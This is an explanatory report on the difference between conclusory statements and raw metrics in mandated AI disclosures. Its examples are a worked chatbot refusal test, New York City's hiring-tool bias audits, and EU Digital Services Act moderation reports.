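# Conclusory Statements and Raw Metrics in Mandated AI Disclosures

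## From a measurement to a published statement

Under mandated AI disclosure, companies must by law publish information about the AI systems they build or use, or file it with a public authority. New York City employers who screen applicants with software must post the results of a yearly bias audit. Online platforms in the European Union must report how much content they remove and how accurate their automated moderation is. In the United States, makers and operators of automated vehicles must report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator. California requires the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk. All of these duties date from 2021 or later.

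Financial reporting had the same problem much earlier. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) say the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US corporate accounting law, made financial audits a common way to detect fraud and confirm that accounts are accurate and complete.

A disclosure of this kind starts with a list of events, such as rejected applicants, deleted posts, crashes or chatbot answers. Someone counts them, divides one count by another, compares the result with a standard and writes a sentence about it. Each step discards information, usually for decent reasons, since few people want to read every record. But a reader who has only the sentence cannot reconstruct the list. The laws differ considerably in how many of these steps a company may take before it publishes.

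### Terms

A *conclusory statement* is a published judgement ("safe", "no bias found", "below the threshold") that comes without the evidence a reader would need to test it. Lawyers use the word for such claims in court papers. Merriam-Webster's *Conclusory* gives the legal sense as an assertion "for which no supporting evidence is offered", and one of its sample sentences concerns allegations too conclusory to survive a motion to dismiss, a request that the judge throw the case out early. A conclusory statement may be true, but people outside the company can't tell whether it is.

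A *raw metric* is a published number, together with the count behind it, that a reader can recompute or compare. It is "raw" only relative to a verdict, because someone has already combined the underlying records. *Record-level data* have one entry per event or decision, before anyone makes totals. *Aggregation* combines many of these cases into one figure, and *disaggregation* splits the figure again by group, language, product or condition. The *denominator* is the number of cases that a rate is a share of, such as the 1,000 in "952 out of 1,000". A *threshold* is the value at which a number turns into a verdict.

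### One test, five statements

In an invented example, a company tests whether its chatbot refuses harmful requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. Its testers send the model 1,000 harmful requests, 100 in each of ten languages, and grade each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The model complies twice in each of nine languages and 30 times in the tenth, for a total of 48 failures and 952 refusals.

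The company could now publish the sentence "our model refuses harmful requests". This describes 952 of the cases fairly but is false for the other 48. The company could have published the same sentence after 999 refusals or after 700, so a reader learns almost nothing from it about the test.

It could instead announce that the model "passes our 95% threshold". That is a little better because it tells the reader the minimum the result must have met. It is still conclusory because the company has published the threshold and the verdict but not the measurement. The reader also has to guess which figure the company compared with the threshold. The pooled rate of 95.2% passes, but if the company had applied the threshold to each language separately, nine languages would have passed and the tenth would have missed by 25 percentage points. The model would also have failed a pooled threshold of 96%,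 and an outsider cannot know whether the company chose 95% before or after it saw the result.

The third option is to publish the number itself, 95.2% refused. Without a denominator, this tells a reader little, because a company that got 20 refusals from 21 requests could print the same figure. With the denominator, a reader can judge how much luck was involved. For example, a model whose true refusal rate was 94% would still pass a 95% threshold on 1,000 requests about one time in ten. The denominator can also reveal exclusions. If the company left out the tenth language as "experimental", the rate would rise to 882 out of 900, or 98%, and a reader might notice the omission only if the 900 appeared next to the rate.

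What the pooled figure cannot show is where the failures fall. A model that failed four or five times in every language would also score 95.2%, and it would be a rather different product for anyone who writes in the tenth. For that a reader needs the fourth form, a table by language:

| Language | Requests | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of languages 1 to 9 | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Language 10 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
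| All | 1,000 | 952 | 95.2% |

Readers can also use the table to weight the languages differently. The test weighted them equally, although real users write in some more than others. If half of the company's users wrote in the tenth language and sent similar requests, the refusal rate in practice would be closer to 84%.

The fifth form is the log, which has one row per request and records the language, the wording, the model's answer, the grade, the date and the model version. A reader of the log might find that most of the 30 failures concern one subject, or that the graders marked an answer as a refusal when it began with an apology but then supplied the instructions. Only the log lets an outsider dispute the grading. It is also the only form the company has a plain reason to withhold, because it contains 48 answers that the model should never have written.

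### What an outsider can check

An outsider might want to recompute a disclosed figure, apply a different threshold to it, compare it across firms or years, check it against another source, or rerun the test. The five forms of the refusal result differ greatly in how far they allow each use.

| Published form | Recompute | Apply another threshold | Compare firms or years | Cross-check | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
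| "Refuses harmful requests" | No | No | No | No | No |
| "Passes our 95% threshold" | No | No | Pass or fail only | Pass or fail only | No |
| 95.2% of 1,000 refused | The division only | To the whole | Overall, if the tests match | Overall figure | No |
| Table by language | Totals from their parts | To each language | By language, if the tests match | By language | No |
| Log of requests | From the grades upwards | To any grouping | Yes, if the tests match | Case by case | Yes, with the test settings and access to the model |

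*AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, examined the documents that AI developers were issuing voluntarily. These were model cards, which describe how a developer tested a model and what it found, and system cards, which do the same for a whole product. Meta's card for its LLaMA language model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a web collection called CCNet and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, released a few months later, Meta mentioned only a "new mix of data" that excluded data from its own products, so readers could not compare the training data of even these two models. The NTIA also noted that such differences make it hard to tell whether a developer is hiding information or doesn't have it.

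Cross-checking a result requires a second party that has measured the same thing, and for AI models there usually isn't one. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered more than 101,000 published test results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. They also found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5%. That cut-off does not account for sampling error, so some of the 94 differences may be noise. Even so, they are a reason to be cautious about relying on a single reporter.

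Their system also breaks down real scores, as the table by language does the invented one. It traces each score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks to a single subset and scoring rule. For example, it traces the claim that the model GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, to accuracy on one part of one version, called MATH-500.

To rerun a test, the tester needs the questions and also settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of an answer. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings. On 180 pairings that both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures cover only what reached the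 researchers' database, so a setting that a developer published in a long report but nobody transcribed would presumably count as missing. The database also leans towards English-language tests and the most advanced models.

An outsider who cannot rerun a company's test may still be able to run a different one. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least "black-box" access, meaning that they can send queries of their own choosing and see the outputs, but cannot see the system's inner workings. Anyone already has this access to a public chatbot, so a reader who doubts the statement "our model refuses harmful requests" can try a few. But a rejected job applicant cannot query the employer's screening software, and the public cannot query a model that a developer uses only in-house. In those cases, outsiders have little to go on beyond what the company discloses.

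### What a law can fix

A legislature that wants disclosure can specify what companies measure, how they summarise it, and who sees it, or leave any of these choices to the companies.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools and the publication of "a summary of the results". On its face, a company might have met the publication requirement with one reassuring sentence. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) then required the summary to give, for each sex, race and ethnicity category, the number of applicants, their selection or scoring rate, and an impact ratio, which is the group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. The agency published two drafts and held two hearings before adopting the rule, and only the final version spelled out that the summary must include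 the applicant counts and the number of people whose category was unknown.

By contrast, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does not specify a metric, a denominator or a threshold. Its text appears in AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. With each new model, it must also publish "summaries" of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. On the wording alone, "passes our 95% threshold" might well count as a summary of results.

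One argument for leaving the form of disclosure open is that tests go out of date. A fixed refusal test from 2023 would be of little use now. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench the wrong practice, while a late one may leave the public exposed. SB 53 tries to avoid both problems by having companies, which hold most of the expertise, design the tests and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify it. The NTIA takes the opposing view that disclosure in whatever form the discloser likes is less useful for accountability than standard, regular disclosure. Much depends on whether public bodies actually verify the evidence, because without that the flexible approach leaves outsiders with only the company's word.

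A law can prescribe the form of a summary, as the European Union's rules for platforms show. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other internet intermediaries, already required reports on content moderation. But companies used different formats and understood the data categories differently, which made the reports hard to compare, as the European Commission explains in *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. The Commission therefore imposed common templates and reporting periods. The templates cover removals, account suspensions, the accuracy of automated systems and the make-up of moderation staff, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils new transparency rules under DSA for intermediary service providers*. Companies began to collect data on the new basis in July 2025, and the first common reports were due in February 2026,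 according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

Who sees the information is a separate question from how detailed it is. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash reports under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires named manufacturers and operators to report some crashes within five days and others monthly. NHTSA then posts data files for anyone to download. These public files can contain less than the regulator holds. The consumer group Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that companies may claim confidentiality for three fields, including the written description of the crash.

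In California, who sees a disclosure depends on its subject. Developers publish summaries of their risk assessments for released models, which they may redact where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. They send summaries of the risks from models they use internally only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests, as are reports of critical safety incidents, which are due within 15 days. From 2027 the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated report on those incidents each year.

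New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts much of the same text, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. The codified version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states.

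A public table reaches rivals, journalists, researchers and the people the system affects, some of whom will have both the motive and the data to find a mistake. It also reaches people who would misuse it. A regulator can receive the whole log of harmful requests in confidence, ask follow-up questions and impose penalties. But outsiders then have to trust that the regulator reads the log, and they may eventually see only an aggregate made by the regulator. A law can require both, with the full log sent to the regulator and a table broken down by language published online.

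Company accounts show the flattering figures alongside the full ones. A US listed company that publicises an adjusted profit must also publish a line-by-line reconciliation with the standard figure. An outside auditor then signs an opinion on the accounts as a whole. The largest platforms in the EU must also undergo a yearly independent audit.

| Regime | Who must disclose | To whom | In what form |
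|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring audits | Employers and employment agencies that screen people with automated tools | The public, on the employer's website | Counts, rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity |
| EU platform reports | Online intermediaries, including platforms and search engines | The public | Common template, yearly; twice a year for the largest |
| EU statements of reasons | Online platforms | A public EU database | One record per moderation decision |
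| US automated-driving crash reports | Manufacturers and operators named in the order | The regulator, which posts data files | One report per crash, with some fields open to confidentiality claims |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for the largest | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | Framework and summaries in public; incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence |
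| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for the largest | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the office |
| US company accounts | Listed companies | Investors and the public | Standard accounts, with a reconciliation for adjusted figures |
| Audit opinions | Outside auditors of listed companies and of the largest EU platforms | Investors or regulators, and the public | Signed opinion |

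## Hiring audits in New York City: impact ratios and missing data

New York City's rules for Local Law 144 define the count, rate and ratio that employers must publish for each group of applicants, so employers have little freedom in how they calculate these figures. They have much more freedom in deciding whether the law applies to them and which applicants to count.

### Who has to publish

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that such a tool must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which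 enforces the law, considers the second condition met only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached.

An employer falls under the law if a résumé score makes up 40% of a decision and two other criteria make up 30% each, but not if all three count equally. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*. Applicants cannot see the weights.

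An independent auditor must conduct the yearly audit, and a covered employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, job advertisement or applicant, so the cost of ignoring it is unclear. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, based on one violation fined at the top rate every day of the year.

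### How an auditor calculates the ratio

The auditor starts with a list of applicants and what the tool did with each one. Some tools either advance an applicant or do not. For these, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants whom the tool advanced. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Auditing the Audits*. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, and the men's is 1.

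Other tools only give each applicant a score. For these tools, the rules replace the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then calculates the impact ratio in the same way.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for each race and ethnicity category used in federal employment reports, and for each combination of the two. With two sexes and seven race and ethnicity categories, a full audit of one tool has 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios. The auditor excludes applicants of unknown race or sex from these calculations, and the summary reports only how many there were.

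An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The agency added this exception because small groups produce unreliable ratios, which is a reasonable concern. If a tool advances half of all applicants and treats everyone alike, a group of 20 will still get fewer than four-fifths of its expected selections about 13% of the time by chance. But the exception depends on a group's share of the data, while the effect of chance depends on its absolute size. In an audit of 10,000 applicants, an auditor may drop a group of 199, for which the same shortfall would occur by chance in about one audit in 400. Wright and colleagues found that employers had used this exception to omit 20% of the ratios in the audits they read, mostly for Indigenous groups.

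Neither the law nor the rules set a minimum impact ratio, so readers usually apply the federal *four-fifths rule*. Under this rule, which dates from guidelines of 1978, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio under 0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls it "merely a rule of thumb", and a court can find discrimination when the ratio is above 0.8 or find none when it is below. New York's law doesn't mention the rule. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 meets the publication duty by publishing that figure, and the city agency's guidance confirms that the employer may keep using the tool under this law, though other discrimination law still applies.

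New York City's hiring audit law requires companies to publish a raw metric, the impact ratio, and leaves readers to judge whether it shows bias. Some news outlets incorrectly reported in 2023 that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of bias.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues tried to read every audit that employers had published between July 2023, when the law took effect, and early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking through careers pages, auditors' websites and search engine results. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job in one year as one audit. Some employers posted the new year's audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old figures. One report disappeared from its website before the team had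 saved a proper copy, so they excluded it.

Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb. The researchers also treated each breakdown (by sex, by race, and by the two combined) as a separate set of results, and 23% of the sets contained a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from a breakdown by sex alone, so none would have appeared if the city had required only that breakdown. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool had favoured White applicants over a non-White group by more than the rule allows. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the rest.

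The city's definition divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so a ratio can never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. One auditor divided by the highest rate among groups larger than 2% of the data, and others combined data in ways that made some other group the benchmark. The choice of benchmark can change whether a group falls above or below 0.8. If a group below the 2% cutoff has a rate of 0.6 and the largest group a rate of 0.5, a third group at 0.45 has a ratio of 0.75 under the city's definition and 0.9 under the auditor's.

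Some reports also gave selection rates that did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants in the same table. Rounding explained some of the discrepancies, but the researchers found no clear reason for the rest. They could spot the discrepancies because the reports included the counts as well as the rates.

The law requires employers to disclose when they first used a tool, but the researchers could not find this date in 86% of the audits. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool screened for. The law doesn't explicitly require employers to disclose the jobs, but without them a reader cannot tell whether an impact ratio applies to cashiers or engineers.

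### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for a large majority of applicants in several. The published ratios leave these people out, so they are accurate only if these applicants fared much as the others did. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how wrong the ratios could be.

Take a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and let *x* be the number of applicants whose group nobody knows. At one extreme all *x* belong to this group and the tool rejected every one of them. At the other extreme all *x* belong to it and the tool selected every one. The group's true selection rate must therefore satisfy

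s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x).

Dividing both ends by the rate of the most-selected group, which the researchers hold fixed, gives the lowest and highest possible impact ratio.

For example, suppose an audit lists 200 applicants in a group, 90 of whom the tool selected, and another 100 applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose also that the top group's selection rate is 0.5. The published rate for the first group is 90/200, or 0.45, and its published impact ratio is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, well above the four-fifths threshold. The table shows how the 100 unknown applicants could change that ratio.

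| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 90/200 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All in the group, none selected | 90/300 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All in the group, all selected | 190/300 = 0.63 | 1.27 |
| 40 in the group, none selected | 90/240 = 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 40 in the group, all selected | 130/240 = 0.54 | 1.08 |

The true ratio could lie anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. It would fall below 0.8 if just 26 of the 100 people were rejected members of the group. At the upper end, the group would have the highest selection rate, 0.63, and the former top group, at 0.5, would drop to a ratio of 0.79.

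Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. Some of these ratios were already below 0.8 as published. The bound for each group also assumes that every unknown applicant belonged to it, which cannot be true of all groups at once, so the 70% is not an estimate of how many ratios were really that low. Gerchick and colleagues call the bounds demonstrative and also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. The last two rows of the table apply this assumption to a group that makes up 40% of the known applicants. Under it, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 falls to 28%. The researchers interpreted earlier research to mean that people who withhold their race or sex are unlikely to mirror those who give it, so the 28% may be too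 low.

For very small groups, the bounds are too wide to be useful. If an audit lists three Native Hawaiian applicants and 100 applicants of unknown race, nearly any impact ratio is possible.

The researchers could do this analysis from public documents because the rules require employers to publish the number of people left out of the calculations. They could not have done it with a ratio of 0.9 published without that count. Although the law requires numbers, one vendor made a conclusory statement that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit gave neither the number of applicants in each group nor the number whose group was unknown, so outsiders could not compute even a rough bound on its results.

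Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report the tool's overall results for applicants of unknown race or sex. If, in the example, the tool selected 45 of these 100 applicants, then at most 55 rejected and 45 selected applicants among them can belong to the demographic group being measured. This narrows the possible range of the impact ratio from 0.60–1.27 to 0.71–1.10. The employer already has the number selected, because counting it doesn't require knowing anyone's race or sex.

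### Whose applicants

The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, because a single employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful audit. But employers set up the same tool differently, including by choosing different cutoff scores for an interview. Suppose one employer has 900 male and 900 female applicants and advances half of each, while a second has 100 of each and advances 50 men and 25 women. The second employer's impact ratio is 0.5. Together, the two employers advanced 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.95, and both can post that number on their websites.

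Researchers disagree about how much of its own data an employer must add to the pool. Wright and colleagues understand the rules to require a contribution from each employer that relies on the pool, while Gerchick and colleagues say that an employer could in theory post an audit with little or none of its own data. When an employer posted an audit, the researchers often could not work out how much of the data came from that employer.

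Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures for some groups, down to the number of applicants, in audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted for HireVue's tools. They call these "silent duplicates" because none of the reports explained the repetition. The most likely cause is that the audits pooled data from several employers, though the researchers could not rule out a shared analysis or coincidence. All the duplicates appeared in audits by one firm, DCI Consulting Group. A reader who counts four employers with good results may therefore be counting some of the same results more than once.

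Where there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the rules allow "test data", which can be almost anything. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used historical data, and the researchers could not tell which the remaining 9% used. One employer published ratios in the form the city requires from an audit of invented applicants, whose scores came from Python's random.uniform function, which picks numbers at random from a range. With random scores, about the same share of every group will score above the median, so in a large enough sample the impact ratios will be close to 1 regardless of how the hiring tool treats real applicants. Another employer published ratios in the required form from test data that produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

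### Scores above the median

For scoring tools, using the median is a problem even when the data are good. Few employers interview all of the top half of their applicants. Their cutoffs are often much higher, and a tool can treat two groups alike in the middle of the range but differently near the top. In the following hypothetical example, 1,000 applicants from each of two groups receive scores.

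| Bar for advancing | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median (top 50%) | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Top 25% | 280 | 220 | 0.79 |
| Top 5% | 65 | 35 | 0.54 |

The audit would report a ratio of 1.00 for both groups, but an employer that interviews the top 5% would advance nearly two people from group A for each one from group B. The audit can also overstate the disparity, if an employer uses scores only to reject the lowest tenth and the groups differ mainly around the middle. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities along the whole range of scores and to describe the cutoffs that employers use.

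An impact ratio also does not measure what happens before the decision. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate in hiring and lending tasks, measures how often an agent demands extra evidence about candidates from some groups but not others. Current hiring audits do not measure this. The test also checks whether one candidate gets a lower score than another when both receive the same decision, a difference that selection rates would not show.

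### An even hiring rate in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports real figures of this kind across a whole hiring process at a public employment agency in Spain. It examines about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, the city's job-matching service, for the years 2017 to 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy. For each employer's vacancy, an analyst at the agency chooses search terms, runs them through a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles that come back and sends the employer a shortlist.

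Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 93% of men's, well above four-fifths. Galdón-Clavell found larger gaps in shortlisting for some types of job. For vacancies paying between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. For full-time jobs the rates were 9.00% and 11.87%, a ratio of 0.758. In low-paid jobs and part-time jobs women did as well as men or slightly better, with ratios of 1.010 and 1.032. The gap was therefore in the jobs with more pay and more hours, and a single figure for all vacancies averaged these with jobs that had no gap.

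The year examined also mattered. Men's and women's shortlisting rates differed by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 but by under 1.3 points in 2022, so an auditor who looked only at 2022 would have found a small gap. Shortlisting rates for both sexes fell by about half over the same period, which makes it hard to say whether the process became fairer or just more competitive.

The study has weaknesses. The ratios of 0.786 and 0.758 are not far below 0.8, and without data on qualifications or experience, Galdón-Clavell could not compare women and men who were equally suited to a job. The platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates may each have contributed to the ratios, and the records do not separate their effects. Gender was missing from 24% of records, a problem the New York audits share. The agency also did not systematically collect what happened after it sent off a shortlist,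 so the even hiring figure may be incomplete. The study comes from Eticas, a company whose business is auditing AI systems.

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit under New York's law would have passed the Barcelona system as non-discriminatory. This goes a little too far, because the New York rules measure the stage at which the tool acts, which in Barcelona is closer to shortlisting than to hiring, and they do not provide for a pass-or-fail verdict. But the rules would not have required an auditor to separate full-time from part-time jobs or to split the results by salary, and the finding depends on those splits.

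### Employers that publish nothing

All evidence from New York so far comes from the few employers that published an audit. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on job sites. The team drew 391 employers at random from a list of firms that had hired Cornell graduates or ranked highly as providers of internships. Only 18 of them (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool. Students who found no report clicked through 19 pages on average before giving up.

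The 18 audits found among 391 employers don't establish a compliance rate, because nobody outside the firms knows how many of them the law covers, although Galdón-Clavell describes all 391 as covered. If all 391 used a covered tool, about 5% complied, and if only those 18 did, every covered employer complied. An employer without a public audit may not use such software, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may have an audit it hasn't published. Because each employer judges for itself whether its tool "substantially" assists a decision, an outsider who finds no audit cannot call that a violation. Wright and colleagues named this situation *null compliance*. The term describes what the public can know, and an employer in this state may be fully within the law.

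The team surveyed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed the survey said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. Another employer had posted a full audit under a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

Wright and colleagues wrote that 96% of the published audit reports "included impact ratios above the 0.8" line, and later authors have repeated this as the share of audits that pass. The figure must be a share of ratios, because the 18 postings contained 13 different reports, and no whole number out of 13 or 18 comes to 96%. Nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8, which puts 97.7% above the line, so the 96% doesn't quite fit the ratios either. The nine low ratios could all be in one report or spread over nine of the 13, so the share of reports with no low ratio could be anywhere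 from 31% to 92%.

This also removes most of the apparent conflict with the 53% of audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio below 0.8. If each ratio independently had the 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8 suggested by the Cornell figures, about four in ten audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one. The later collection was also much larger.

The published ratios may not represent the tools in use. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, possibly because a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination suit. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers withhold bad results, but the pattern they found is what one would expect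 if employers did.

### Enforcement

An agency with the power to ask questions could resolve many of these cases, but the city's agency mostly did not ask during the first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The agency had relied on complaints, which rarely reached it. The city's 311 information line misrouted 75% of the test calls made by the comptroller's staff, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the line told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it concerned.

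The agency had also examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how employers had posted the results. The agency had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The difference in findings is a good argument for the detail that the rules require, because the comptroller's staff could dispute the agency's finding only because the posted audits contained enough detail to review. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by academics and civil-liberties groups, so neither review covered employers that had posted nothing.

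The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to search for violations beyond the complaints it receives, to study why complaints are so rare, or to investigate fully the possible violations the comptroller found. The agency said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. Given how the law works, it would lack such evidence whether or not non-compliance was widespread. Timko and Schmidt, who report the city's reply, work for DCI, the consultancy whose reports contained the duplicated results. DCI sells these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement. Their account of the comptroller's main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

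The agency has since changed leadership and grown. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert dated November 17, describes a commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the consumer-protection arm of the Federal Trade Commission and has spent ten months on an aggressive programme with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Most of the initiatives described concern prices, fees and subscriptions, but algorithmic decision-making is on the list, and WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas. If the agency uses that power on hiring tools, it could find out how much weight an employer gives its software, which determines whether the employer has to publish anything.

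## Platform reports in the European Union: error rates and counts

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report their moderation decisions in two ways. They publish periodic reports with totals and error rates, and they send a record of each decision, such as removing a post or suspending an account, to a public database that the European Commission, the EU's executive, maintains. Anyone can add up the records and compare the sum with the total in the report. Outsiders cannot check a New York hiring audit this way, because only the companies involved have the applicant records.

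### What platforms must publish

Companies that carry or host other people's content have had to report on their moderation since February 2024, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Micro and small firms are exempt. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU count as "very large" and must report twice a year and assess the risks of their own services.

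When a platform removes or restricts a user's post, it must give that user a *statement of reasons* explaining the decision and naming the law or platform rule behind it. The European Commission has published anonymised copies in its database since September 2023. Each copy records the grounds, the type of content, the dates and whether the platform used automation. It omits the post and the user's identity, so outsiders can count the decisions but cannot judge whether any of them was right.

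The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template for the reports, which the largest platforms first used in their reports on the second half of 2025. These platforms must publish within two months of the end of each half-year. They must keep every version of a report online for five years and mark corrected versions, so they cannot lawfully overwrite last year's figures with this year's, as some New York employers did.

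Much of the template consists of counts. Platforms report how many measures they took on their *own initiative*, without a prior order from a national authority or a formal notice. A formal notice is a report of illegal content through the channel that Article 16 of the Act requires every platform to offer. Some notices come from *trusted flaggers*, expert organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise. Platforms break down own-initiative measures by category of violation and type of restriction, and report how many resulted from automated detection alone.

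Platforms must also report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems as error rates, with a separate row for each type of system. Very large platforms must break these rates down by each of the EU's 24 official languages. A German video with English subtitles counts towards the English figures if only the subtitles break the rules. If the violation is only in the images, the platform leaves the item out of the language figures.

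The template gives each rate its own row, with one column for the value and another for comments, but it has no field for the number of items tested. A platform must describe its method and its choice of items in a text field of at most 5,000 characters, but it does not have to give a count there. The template is less demanding in this respect than New York's rules, which require the number of applicants in every group.

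### Accuracy, precision and recall

Suppose that an automated system checks 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules, and flags 60.

| | Breaks the rules | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,890 | 9,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are right. Here the system was right about 50 posts it flagged and 9,890 posts it left alone, so its accuracy is 9,940 out of 10,000, or 99.4%. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, which here is 50 out of 60, or 83%. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged, which here is 50 out of 100, or 50%.

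The system missed half of the posts it should have flagged and still scored 99.4% for accuracy, because most posts are harmless and easy to leave alone. A system that never flagged anything would be right about all 9,900 allowed posts and score 99%.

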